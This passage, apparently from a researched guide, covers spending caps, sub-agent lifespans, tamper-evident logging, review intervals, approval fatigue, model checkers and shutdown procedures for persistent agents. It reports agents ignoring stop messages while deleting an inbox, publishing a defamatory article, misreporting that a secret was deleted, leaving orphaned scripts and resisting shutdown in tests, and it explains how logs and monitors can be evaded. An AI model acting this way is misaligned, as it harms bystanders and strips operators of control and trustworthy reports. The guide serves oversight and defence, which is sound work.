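A budget is most useful when an agent suddenly becomes expensive, and nearly useless when the agent is cheap to run. The DN42 scan cost roughly $272 an hour, so a $20 cap would have stopped it in less than five minutes, provided the cap covered the cloud account as well as the model. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux cost about 60 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, so $20 would have paid for 300 days of it. A downloaded model costs its operator only electricity, so a cap at a model supplier never stops it.

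A spending cap is harder to enforce than to set, because a program has to estimate the cost of every call and refuse those that would exceed the cap before the model runs. Afterwards, the operator already owes the money. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, compares several methods of doing this. The popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limit the number of calls but cannot enforce a limit in dollars without an added layer of software.

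A program can overspend even when its limit is set in dollars. In one test, a program with a crude cost estimate spent an average of $0.0090 on Anthropic's models against a cap of $0.0054, because it underestimated requests that included tools. A more careful version, which measured the size of the whole request, never exceeded the cap. The sums are tiny and the averages come from ten runs each, but an error of the same proportion would mean spending about $33 under a $20 cap.

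For a private operator, the simplest arrangement is probably a prepaid balance at the model supplier with automatic top-up switched off. The supplier holds the balance, so the agent cannot add to it unless it has the password to the billing account. A monthly cap resets, so an agent that costs 50 cents an hour could run for 40 hours at the start of every month, indefinitely, under a $20 limit.

Limits that refill are still useful. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Anthropic, recommends replacing yes-or-no permissions with budgets that account for how many actions an agent takes, how fast it takes them and how easily someone can reverse them. These budgets limit what one bad loop can do in an hour, but something else has to end the run.

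A cap on actions is closer to what Zittrain had in mind. An agent that is allowed *N* actions and takes *a* per hour stops after *N*/*a* hours, whatever the model costs. But actions differ so much that a single total means little. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking with just one. It makes more sense to set a separate limit for each kind of action, such as a thousand file reads a day, five public posts in the whole run, and no changes to anything that belongs to someone else.

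The counter for a cap has to be outside the agent, whatever the cap counts. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely and accepts only limits that would still hold. The framework is for companies running server clusters, and the paper includes no measurements of how well it works. But a hobbyist can apply the same test. A spending limit in the agent's instructions fails it because an attacker who controls the agent can ignore those instructions.

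### Lifespans for sub-agents

Agents can start sub-agents to work on part of a task in the background. If the main agent ends and no stop signal reaches its sub-agents, they may keep running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, recommends time limits that automatically shut down orphaned agents, and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use. These measures are backstops for when a shutdown fails.

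According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a sub-agent has no run timeout of its own by default, but the operator or the agent that starts it can set one. The sample configuration uses 900 seconds. By default, sub-agents cannot start further sub-agents, and a session can have at most five active at once. OpenClaw also archives sub-agent sessions after 60 minutes, but an operator should not rely on this as a time limit, because restarting the Gateway wipes the pending timers.

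*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission a time to live and requires that a child's not exceed its parent's, or τ(child) ≤ τ(parent). An operator who applies this rule to sub-agents should compare their expiry times, not only their durations. Suppose the main agent has a 24-hour lease and, in hour 23, starts a sub-agent that may also run for 24 hours. The durations satisfy the rule, but the sub-agent can run until hour 47. If each agent starts a sub-agent just before it ends, and each sub-agent may run for S hours, d levels of sub-agents can extend a run of T hours to nearly T + dS hours. The run stays within T hours if every sub-agent expires no later than its parent.

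None of this covers ordinary programs that an agent leaves running. The two endless scripts that Ash started to monitor a file were not sub-agents, so a limit on sub-agents would not have stopped them. Only an end date for the machine covers everything running on it.

### What to write down before the start

An operator should settle these limits before there is a run that they would like to continue. For one person with one agent, half a page is enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that heavy procedures in organisations drive people to create agents without registering them, and a hobbyist facing a long form will presumably just not fill it in. The same review describes an "authorization envelope", a record of which operations an agent may carry out, on what and for whom, during what period, and how far it may delegate. A plan for an agent like MJ Rathbun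 could cover this and a little more:

- **Purpose:** to find out whether an agent can fix small bugs in scientific software. Ten submissions that maintainers have accepted or rejected will answer the question.
- **End:** Friday at 18:00, the tenth submission or $20 of spending, whichever comes first.
- **Permitted places and actions:** three named projects that accept contributions from AI agents. The agent may read code, run tests and submit fixes. It may not blog, write about people or open new accounts.
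- **Conditions for stopping early:** a complaint from a maintainer, any activity outside the three projects, or a change to the model, the tools or the instruction files that the operator did not make.
- **Who may extend it:** the operator, once, for no longer than the original window, after reading what the agent has submitted. Nobody may extend it through the agent's chat.

Framing the purpose as a question, and defining what would count as an answer, gives the operator a reason to stop. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project an experiment but apparently never decided what result would complete it.

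Changes to the agent should be stopping conditions because the operator approved a particular set-up. An agent that can read a calendar poses different risks once it can also send email. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines when an old permission still applies to an agent whose model, memory or task has changed. MJ Rathbun had changing models and an editable character file, so by the second day it may have become an agent that its operator had never considered approving.

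A private operator is worst off on the last item. In an organisation, one person can run the experiment and another can decide whether to extend it. A lone operator does both, so the decision falls to someone who is curious about what happens next. Giving a friend the power to turn the agent off, but not to extend the run, would be an easy improvement.

### When the limit itself causes trouble

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts the legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that termination may be costly or impractical where an agent works in a high-stakes setting and stopping it would cause significant economic loss. On a smaller scale, an agent that stops while moving files or changing a booking may leave things worse than if it had never begun.

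Most of this harm is avoidable if the run ends in two stages. The agent first stops taking new tasks, early enough before the hard stop to finish even its longest task. With a 24-hour lease and tasks of up to two hours, it starts nothing new after hour 22. Estimates of task length will sometimes be wrong, so the operator should also prefer work that is harmless when incomplete, such as a code submission that changes nothing until a maintainer accepts it. If a sudden stop would endanger somebody, the agent needs a fallback even without a lease, because a power cut could stop it too.

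A more worrying problem is that people get used to renewing. Zittrain acknowledges that users click through permission requests without thinking, and will grant an app any permission just to watch a hamster dance. Reid and colleagues describe the same decline among professional reviewers, whose scrutiny becomes reflexive after repeated requests. An operator who has to renew a lease every day might well be doing it without thinking within a fortnight.

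Even if the operator renews a lease without thinking, the renewal shows that somebody with the password is present, which is enough to prevent an orphaned agent. It does not show that anybody has checked what the agent did. To encourage that check, the operator can renew less often and make each renewal take a few minutes, for instance by having to open the list of the agent's public actions and write one sentence on why the run should continue. The list should come from the services where the agent acted, not from the agent. If the operator still renews without checking, a cap on the number of renewals limits how long the run can last. A tired operator might ask the agent to write a script that renews the lease automatically, which would defeat the purpose of the lease.

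A self-imposed limit won't stop an operator who is determined to keep an agent running, since the operator can restart it with its memory intact. But an operator who restarts the agent by hand has supplied the human intervention that Zittrain asked for. The greater danger is that a service manager or a backup will restart the agent, with its old accounts and unfinished plans, when nobody has decided that it should run again.

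Keeping an agent's memory separate from its permissions solves most of this. *L3M* (2026) describes a design for running agents that modify themselves. Retiring an agent deletes its permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again, but its memory remains until a later clean-up. A copy made from an earlier point in an agent's history gets no wider permissions than the original. A private operator can approximate this by keeping the agent's notes, letting every credential lapse and issuing new ones only after reading the notes. The hours and dollars already used should also carry over, because otherwise seven restarts would turn a 24-hour experiment into one that lasts more than a week.

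Some useful services, such as an agent that watches a server for faults, have to run continuously. These agents can still have a lease, because renewing it before it expires avoids any interruption. The length of the lease can also depend on what the agent is able to do. A 30-day lease exposes other people to very little risk if the agent can only read logs and message its operator, but an agent that can publish or delete should have a much shorter one. If the steps never vary, an ordinary program may do the job without a model.

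That leaves services that other people depend on and that need wide powers around the clock. A lapsed lease may hurt the users, but a very long one may hurt everyone else, and one person cannot resolve this conflict by adjusting the lease length T. These services need a second person who can renew or stop them, and an operator who cannot find one should give the agent fewer powers.

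## Monitoring an agent when nobody is watching

An agent can do harm well before its end date, and until then other people depend on monitoring to protect them. Monitoring works if a person learns of a harmful action soon enough to limit the damage, so logs that nobody reads are of little use.

For monitoring to work, software has to record the action, an alert has to reach a person, and that person then has to understand it and respond. The owner of Ash and Flux could read their exchange but took more than a week to step in, and MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the complaints but left the agent running.

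The delays add up, and the longest one usually matters most. Suppose a program sends an alert one minute after a harmful post, the operator sees it on waking seven hours later, and then spends ten minutes looking for the server password. A faster program would shorten the response by at most one minute.

When an action can't be reversed, as with the cancelled gym booking, even instant detection comes too late. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes between checking a proposed action before it runs, which can prevent harm, and checking the log afterwards, which can only detect it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it comes partly from a company that builds such checks. The distinction is still useful to a private operator, who can review a draft at leisure but can't restore a deleted mailbox by reading the log.

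### What to record

The log should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions. The agent's own account is no substitute, since Ash reported that a secret was gone while the email was still in the mailbox. For one agent, a useful log would contain:

- every tool call, with its exact arguments, result and time, including calls that a rule blocked
- the full text and recipient of every message or post that leaves the machine
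- every change to the memory, the instruction files and the schedule, with the old version and the source of the new text
- spending at the model supplier and on every other paid account
- restarts, changes of model, and each approval the operator gave

Blocked calls are easy to leave out of a log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a signed, timestamped record of each action with outside effects, whether or not the system allowed it. A sudden run of refusals can be the earliest sign of trouble, and Podala Narasimha treats it as strong evidence that someone is trying to inject instructions. Refusals can also fill a log, because a blocked agent often retries. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial control system that avoids this by updating a single row for each kind of unrecognised action instead of adding a row for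 each attempt.

An agent's memory needs its own history, since a list of Friday's tool calls won't explain an action based on a sentence the agent saved on Monday. Ding and colleagues want each stored item to carry its source, its time, and a trail to the later actions that relied on it, so that somebody can undo those actions if the item turns out to be false or planted. In the research they surveyed, this kind of rollback was the rarest capability. They also built a pilot test that scores an agent's memory system on how well it changes and repairs what it has stored, rather than on the quality of its answers. They used the test to illustrate which of the necessary fields current memory software doesn't expose. Ordinary version control can keep at least the edit history of OpenClaw's memory files. With it, MJ Rathbun's operator could have said when the line about not standing down was added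 to SOUL.md.

A thorough log will contain passwords and strangers' emails. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the facts of each action separate from its contents and restricting access to the contents. A private operator can do this with two files and delete the one with the contents sooner.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw's source code as of 5 March 2026 and rated its audit log only partly adequate, because the log is stored in a folder whose contents can be changed. An agent with command-line access could edit or delete the log, for example to free up disk space or because it followed an instruction planted by an attacker.

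The basic remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a second place that accepts new entries but no edits, and to give the agent no password for it. A hash chain makes later tampering visible by giving each entry a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function whose output changes if anything in its input changes. To hide a change to record 40, someone would have to recompute every fingerprint from *h*₄₀ on.

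Someone with full access can rewrite the whole chain, as Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge of their own system. Only a person who holds an earlier copy can then detect the rewrite. Deleting the last fifty entries also goes unnoticed, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If the operator emails the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a friend every evening, both kinds of tampering can be detected for entries made up to that evening. This also prevents the operator from quietly changing those entries after a complaint.

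Even an intact log can be too coarse. When an agent writes and runs a script, the log may show one command while the script sends two hundred requests. The services the agent uses keep their own records, such as the sent-mail folder, the code site's activity page and the cloud bill, and the agent usually can't alter all of them. Shambaugh reconstructed the 59-hour run from such records without access to the agent's machine.

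The monitoring software can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a program meant to verify their log checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They trace this and similar faults to a status signal based on the absence of reported problems, so a disconnected program looked the same as a working one. An operator can guard against this by attempting a harmless but forbidden action once a week and checking that the alert arrives.

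It also helps if the alert doesn't depend on the agent. *ClawKeeper* (2026), a set of protections for OpenClaw, includes a scheduled job in which the agent inspects its own system every day and sends its administrator a report. This may well catch a careless setting. But an attacker who controls the agent also controls the inspection, and if the scheduler breaks, as one did for Shapira and colleagues, no report goes out.

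### How long a harmful action waits

Suppose a person reviews the log every *R* hours, and a harmful action is equally likely at any moment. The person then sees the action an average of *R*/2 hours after it happens, and at most *R* hours after. If the person needs *s* hours to respond, the average total delay is *R*/2 + *s* hours and the maximum is *R* + *s*.

For an action 8 hours into a 59-hour run, like MJ Rathbun's article, with reviews counted from the start, the waits before any response would be:

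| Review interval | Average wait | Longest wait | Wait for an action at hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| Only when the run ends | 29.5 hours | 59 hours | 51 hours |

Reviewing every 6 hours would have been no better here than every 12, because the next review happened to fall at hour 12 on both schedules. If the operator had taken an hour to respond, daily reviews would have left the article online for 17 hours. Reviews every 3 hours would have cut that to 2 hours, but people could still have read and copied it in that time.

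Operators sleep, so they can't review a log every three hours for days on end. When the gaps between reviews are uneven, the average wait between a problem arising at a random time and the next review is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total. An operator who checks every hour from 7:00 to 23:00 has sixteen one-hour gaps and one eight-hour gap, so the average wait is (16 × 1² + 8²) / 48 hours, or 1 hour and 40 minutes. The night accounts for four-fifths of this. Stopping the agent from publishing overnight would help much more than checking every half hour during the day, which would shorten the average wait by only 10 minutes.

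### What a spot check finds

The review calculation is valid only if the operator recognises the harmful action as soon as they open the log. A busy agent can take thousands of actions between reviews, so the operator may be tempted to read only a sample.

Suppose the log has 2,000 actions, 5 of them harmful, and the operator reads 100 chosen at random. Each harmful action has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. An operator who recognises every harmful action they read will therefore find at least one only about 22.6% of the time. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, this drops to about 12%. If the log has just one harmful action, such as publishing a defamatory article, an operator who would always recognise it still finds it only 5% of the time.

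The operator would have to read about 260 actions for an even chance of seeing at least one of the five, and about 900 for a 95% chance. A random sample is good for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, such as badly formatted code, but it's a poor way to find something rare.

### Rules that pause the agent

Software can check all 2,000 actions. An automatic rule might trigger on a message to a new recipient, a deletion, an edit to the agent's own instructions, a jump in spending, or an hour with no log entries. Podala Narasimha recommends a circuit breaker that trips after repeated refusals or repeated failed attempts to fix the same thing. In an unattended run, the rule should pause the agent as well as send an alert, since nobody may read the alert until morning.

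The check has to run where the agent cannot skip it. Kaptein and colleagues contrast voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks a checking program for permission, with enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through that program to reach a tool. If the checking program crashes, the safe default is to block everything. Oswal and Cadeddu list this as a drawback, because any fault in the checker then stops every agent that depends on it. That may mean lost business for a company, but an evening's lost work for a hobbyist whose agent submits bug fixes.

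Simple rules judge one action at a time, but harm often comes from a combination of actions. Reading a private database and emailing an outsider may each be fine, but doing one after the other may leak the data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each proposed action in light of everything the agent has done so far. If rule *j* gives a probability π*ⱼ* that the action breaks it, the combined score is 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*), which is the chance that the action breaks at least one rule if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each give 5% produce a combined score of about 40%, so a cautious operator who keeps adding rules will find the agent constantly paused. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that current scores are closer to measures of severity than to true probabilities, and that an agent whose behaviour shifts gradually may never cross a threshold.

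Even a good rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rule catches all 5 harmful actions among 2,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The operator gets about 25 alerts, 20 of them false. If only one of the 2,000 actions is harmful, about 1 alert in 21 is real. By the fifteenth false alert, most people will have stopped reading carefully.

### Approval, and the people who give it

The operator can require approval before public or irreversible actions. The agent prepares the post or the deletion, and the system holds it until the operator approves, treating no reply as a refusal. Podala Narasimha adds that an approval should apply only to the exact action shown and should expire, so that the agent cannot use it later for something else.

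In practice, Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Careful owners may refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

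A smaller independent experiment found better, though still not reassuring, performance. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. In one example, a user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file name looks ordinary, so no one could tell from the request alone that anything is wrong.

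| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

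Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be chance. Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers much more suspicious than someone whose agent has behaved well for a week. This may partly explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

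Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists it alongside approval fatigue, in which people who approve request after request stop paying attention to them. People showing automation bias can still feel confident in their work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than the others.

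Participants readily spotted defects that caused a visible failure, and this briefly made them more careful. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but operators may likewise not stay careful for long after a failure.

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one until reaching a floor of 20% at the 65th. When the system sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among dozens of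 routine ones.

Turan says that the shape of that result follows from the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the decline but none for the perfect start. Reid and colleagues call the general condition oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before a failure exposes it.

### A second model as checker

A model can check an agent's actions at any hour without fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews each risky action before it runs and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user did not authorise. This checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to allow an action, and removes the tool results so that text planted on a web page cannot reach the checker.

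In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

At those rates, the checker would interrupt the agent needlessly about 8 times in the log of 2,000 actions, which is tolerable. But if each of the 5 harmful actions independently has a 17% chance of being missed, there is a 61% chance that at least one will be. Such a checker is far better than a spot check, but it is not enough on its own for actions that could cause a stranger serious trouble.

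In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. This is worrying for persistent, open-ended agents, which may get only a few vague messages from their operators, leaving the checker little to compare an action with. MJ Rathbun's operator had written "you respond, dont ask me", which a checker could easily take as permission to publish almost anything.

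Claude Code's auto mode does much worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which skip the checker by design. The figure is second-hand, comes from unusually difficult cases, and doesn't predict everyday performance, but it shows that auto mode's results depend heavily on which actions reach the checker.

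When an action is refused, Claude Code's agent can look for a safer approach, but after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session it has to ask a person. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, the program ends instead. This is the right default for an unattended run, provided the server doesn't promptly restart the program.

### Whether supervision defeats the purpose

One objection to this monitoring is that people use agents to avoid doing the work themselves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* attributes both the usefulness and the risk of agents to their autonomy. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request when its consequence was stated. At that speed, reviewing 2,000 actions would take more than 18 hours, which may save the operator no time over fixing the bugs by hand.

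Experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Citing figures from Anthropic, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that newcomers to Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. This approach may be sensible for someone at the keyboard, but it doesn't help an operator who is asleep.

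Most actions don't need a person to review them. The agent can read files, run tests and write drafts without review, while the operator checks any action that is public, costly or hard to undo, or that affects something belonging to someone else. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 actions are of this kind, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones. The operator could review all 40 in about 22 minutes and would see those four. A random sample of 40 would include at least one harmful action only about 10% of the time. People also seem to give larger decisions more thought, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests.

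Sorting actions by their stakes is the weak point. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a model to rate each action from low to high stakes, because the same command can be harmless in one setting and unacceptable in another. Opinions on where to draw the line vary widely. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the pragmatic one rated 87 of 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. A lone operator has only their own opinion to go on, and they also want the agent to get on with the task. When in doubt, the operator should treat an action as high-stakes if a mistake would harm a stranger.

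For an agent like MJ Rathbun, this could mean working through the night and leaving a queue of code submissions and blog posts for the operator to read in the morning. The operator would then send the good ones. The maintainers would review the code anyway, but if the operator sends it unread, they also have to do the checking that the operator skipped.

A review queue causes little trouble when the work can wait eight hours, as a bug fix nearly always can. It doesn't suit an agent that answers strangers in a live chat, where every action is public and a reply the next morning is useless. Selective review doesn't reduce the workload there, because every action needs review. Such an agent should run only while somebody is awake to watch it, or send only replies that a person has written in advance.

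## Stopping an agent and closing it down

An operator can watch an agent take a harmful action and still fail to stop it. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone.

The agent ran on a Mac mini. Yue had asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the framework replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to keep it within what the model can read at once. Her instruction was lost during compaction.

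Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

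Other users pointed out that Yue had never sent the word "stop" by itself. According to PC Gamer, that makes OpenClaw abort the current task, though the user may have to repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Commenters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said the same. Yue's longer messages, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation. PC Gamer's writer found it odd that she hadn't tried the single word and raised the possibility that the story wasn't real. The evidence is mostly her own posts. Even so, a user in a panic shouldn't have to remember the exact wording of a stop command.

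The stop that worked required Yue to be near the machine. An operator needs one that works from anywhere and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Yue may have been able to stop the deletions from her phone by removing the agent's access in the email account's settings, which should have worked whatever the Mac mini was doing. A lost instruction and a chat message that the framework didn't treat as a command are enough to explain why the agent kept going, although researchers have found in controlled tests that some current models sometimes act to prevent their own shutdown.

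### What each kind of stop leaves running

People use "stop" for at least five different actions.

| Method | What it acts on | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | The conversation | Everything, if the model doesn't read the message or follow it |
| Pause or abort command | The framework's current task | Scheduled jobs, and sub-agents that the command doesn't reach |
| Forced stop of the process | The program on the machine | Separate programs the agent started; the agent itself, if something restarts it |
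| Revocation | One account, at the service that issued the key | The agent, with its other accounts |
| Removal of the server | The machine and its disk | Copies elsewhere, other machines the agent rented, posts already scheduled |

Pausing the agent suits an operator who suspects a problem but isn't sure, because it destroys nothing. But it leaves every key valid and every job scheduled, so the operator should decide within a day whether to resume the agent or shut it down.

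A forced stop often fails because the server's operating system restarts the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the framework's stop command prevents this restart, but the Gateway can still start at the next login or reboot. If the hosting company reboots the server for maintenance a month later, the agent may start running again. On a Mac, an extra option keeps the Gateway stopped after a reboot. OpenClaw has no such option on Linux, so the operator has to disable the service with the operating system's own tools, or "mask" it, which blocks even a deliberate start.

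Success messages can also mislead. An operator who requests a stop through OpenClaw's chat gets the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop", which confirms only that the framework has accepted the request. The agent may still be running. A command to stop a service that isn't installed also counts as successful, so an operator who logs in under the wrong account could be told the stop succeeded while the agent keeps running.

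An orderly stop may also be slow. On Linux, the Gateway can give work in progress up to 315 seconds to finish before cancelling it, compared with 5 seconds on a Mac, according to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*. The longer limit makes sense for a task that would do harm if stopped halfway, but an agent that deletes an email every ten seconds could delete about 30 more in that time.

### Shutting down a rented server

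The steps below apply when the agent uses a hosted model and the operator can open the hosting company's control panel on a phone or a second computer. The operator can first send the agent the single word "stop", which takes a few seconds and may halt the current task, but shouldn't wait for an answer.

1. Block outgoing connections in the host's firewall, which is outside the server and therefore harder for the agent to change. Keep a way in for the operator's own login. Some firewalls let open connections continue, so check the server's traffic graph. If traffic persists, switch the server off and start it in rescue mode, which many hosts offer and which gives access to the disk without starting the installed system.
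2. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, starting with the model keys and any that let it publish or spend money. Include any keys that the agent created. Sign out all open sessions as well, because changing a password doesn't always end them.
3. Disable everything that could start the agent again. This means masking the service, disabling the jobs in the framework's schedule, and looking through the operating system's own timers for entries the agent added.
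4. End the Gateway and its sub-agents, then every other program running under the agent's user account, including any scripts like the two that Ash left running.
5. Copy the logs, memory, instruction files and schedule to another place, or take a snapshot of the whole disk.
6. Check from outside that the activity has ceased.

Cutting the network connection comes first because it blocks every service the agent reaches from that machine at once. Revoking access account by account takes longer. At two minutes per account, an agent with ten accounts would keep access to the last one for twenty minutes. Cutting the connection also separates the agent from its hosted model, which it needs to choose its next action, so the operator can take the remaining steps without rushing. However, a stop command sent through Telegram will no longer arrive, so the operator has to log in to the server.

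A firewall doesn't stop what the agent has set up elsewhere. In the DN42 case, blocking the agent's own server would not have stopped any machines it had rented through its operator's Amazon account, which is why revoking the agent's access comes next. Even after access is revoked, a service may finish a job it has already accepted. Reid and colleagues note that when agents pass long tasks to one another, a change in permissions has to interrupt the work, since a check at the start of the task won't catch a later change.

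The operator has to disable the automatic restart before stopping the process, or the Gateway will be running again within seconds. The operator then copies the files once the process has ended and they have stopped changing. If the operator suspects somebody is tampering with the logs, it's better to take one snapshot as soon as the network is off and a second at the end.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a different order for a suspected break-in. The operator stops the Gateway, closes it to outside connections, restricts who can message it, and only then rotates (replaces) the credentials. This order is quicker for someone already at the keyboard. It also avoids the risk that a running agent could read any new key the operator installs. The order given here avoids the same risk if the operator cancels keys during the shutdown but issues no new ones until it is complete.

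For the outside check, the operator can look at the services' own records, including the date each key was last used. The operator can also quickly test whether a revocation worked by trying the revoked key from another computer. The operator has to keep checking for longer than the longest interval on the agent's schedule, because a leftover heartbeat will show up within half an hour but a weekly job may take a week.

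### How the order changes at home

At home, if the agent uses a hosted model, the operator can unplug the network cable or turn off the wifi, then follow the same order. An agent with a downloaded model can keep deleting files on the machine and any connected drive even offline, so the operator should end the process first, by holding down the power button if necessary. A sudden power cut may lose the last few log entries or damage a file, but that is a reasonable risk if the agent is already destroying files. The operator should disconnect the machine from the network before turning it on again, because the agent may start automatically.

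An operator who is away from home may have no route to the machine except the agent's chat. In that case revocation comes first, since the settings of an email account or a code-sharing site open on any phone. A remotely controlled power plug or the router's own app can then cut the machine off, provided the agent has no access to either. (A plug won't turn off a laptop, which has a battery.)

Operators can also set up remote login in advance. This is especially useful on a Mac, where OpenClaw rejects a stop command from the agent's own command line and the command must be run from outside. If an operator messages the agent to run it, OpenClaw will reject the command and the Gateway will keep running.

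### Sub-agents and recursive shutdown

Sub-agents can keep running after the main agent stops unless the framework supports recursive shutdown, which stops an agent and everything it started. Reid and colleagues recommend treating this as a core capability of any agent that delegates work to others. They credit the idea to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) by Shavit and colleagues.

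In rough outline, the main agent in a sound shutdown would first stop creating sub-agents. It would then signal the existing ones to stop, and each of them would signal any that it had started. The framework would wait for confirmations and forcibly end any agent that hadn't confirmed. The main agent would end last, because it may hold the only list of the sub-agents it started. If it has already crashed, it can't send the signal, so the framework should keep a second copy of the list.

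OpenClaw does much of this when the user sends `/stop` in the chat where the work began. The command aborts the work, clears the queue, cancels the active sub-agents and reports any it failed to stop. But if a program sends OpenClaw an ordinary abort call without naming a particular run, the sub-agents keep running. An operator who builds a stop button for a phone could easily use that call by mistake.

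A sub-agent's absence from the list of active sub-agents is weak evidence that it has ended. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if OpenClaw has no record of a sub-agent's end and can't verify that something is still running it, the sub-agent stops counting as active after two hours, or later if it had a longer time limit. In the framework described in Cloudflare's developer documentation, a forced stop ends a sub-agent immediately, but the next call to it starts it again with its storage intact. To keep it stopped, the operator has to stop whatever is making the calls.

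Recursive shutdown can stop only the agents that the operator has authority over. Reid and colleagues propose a framework based on authority, which sorts systems by the rules that bind all the agents involved. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can stop them all. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under shared terms, as on a marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents, though the shared platform can limit what passes between them. In *open environments*, agents deal with strangers' agents, and no central authority can order a halt.

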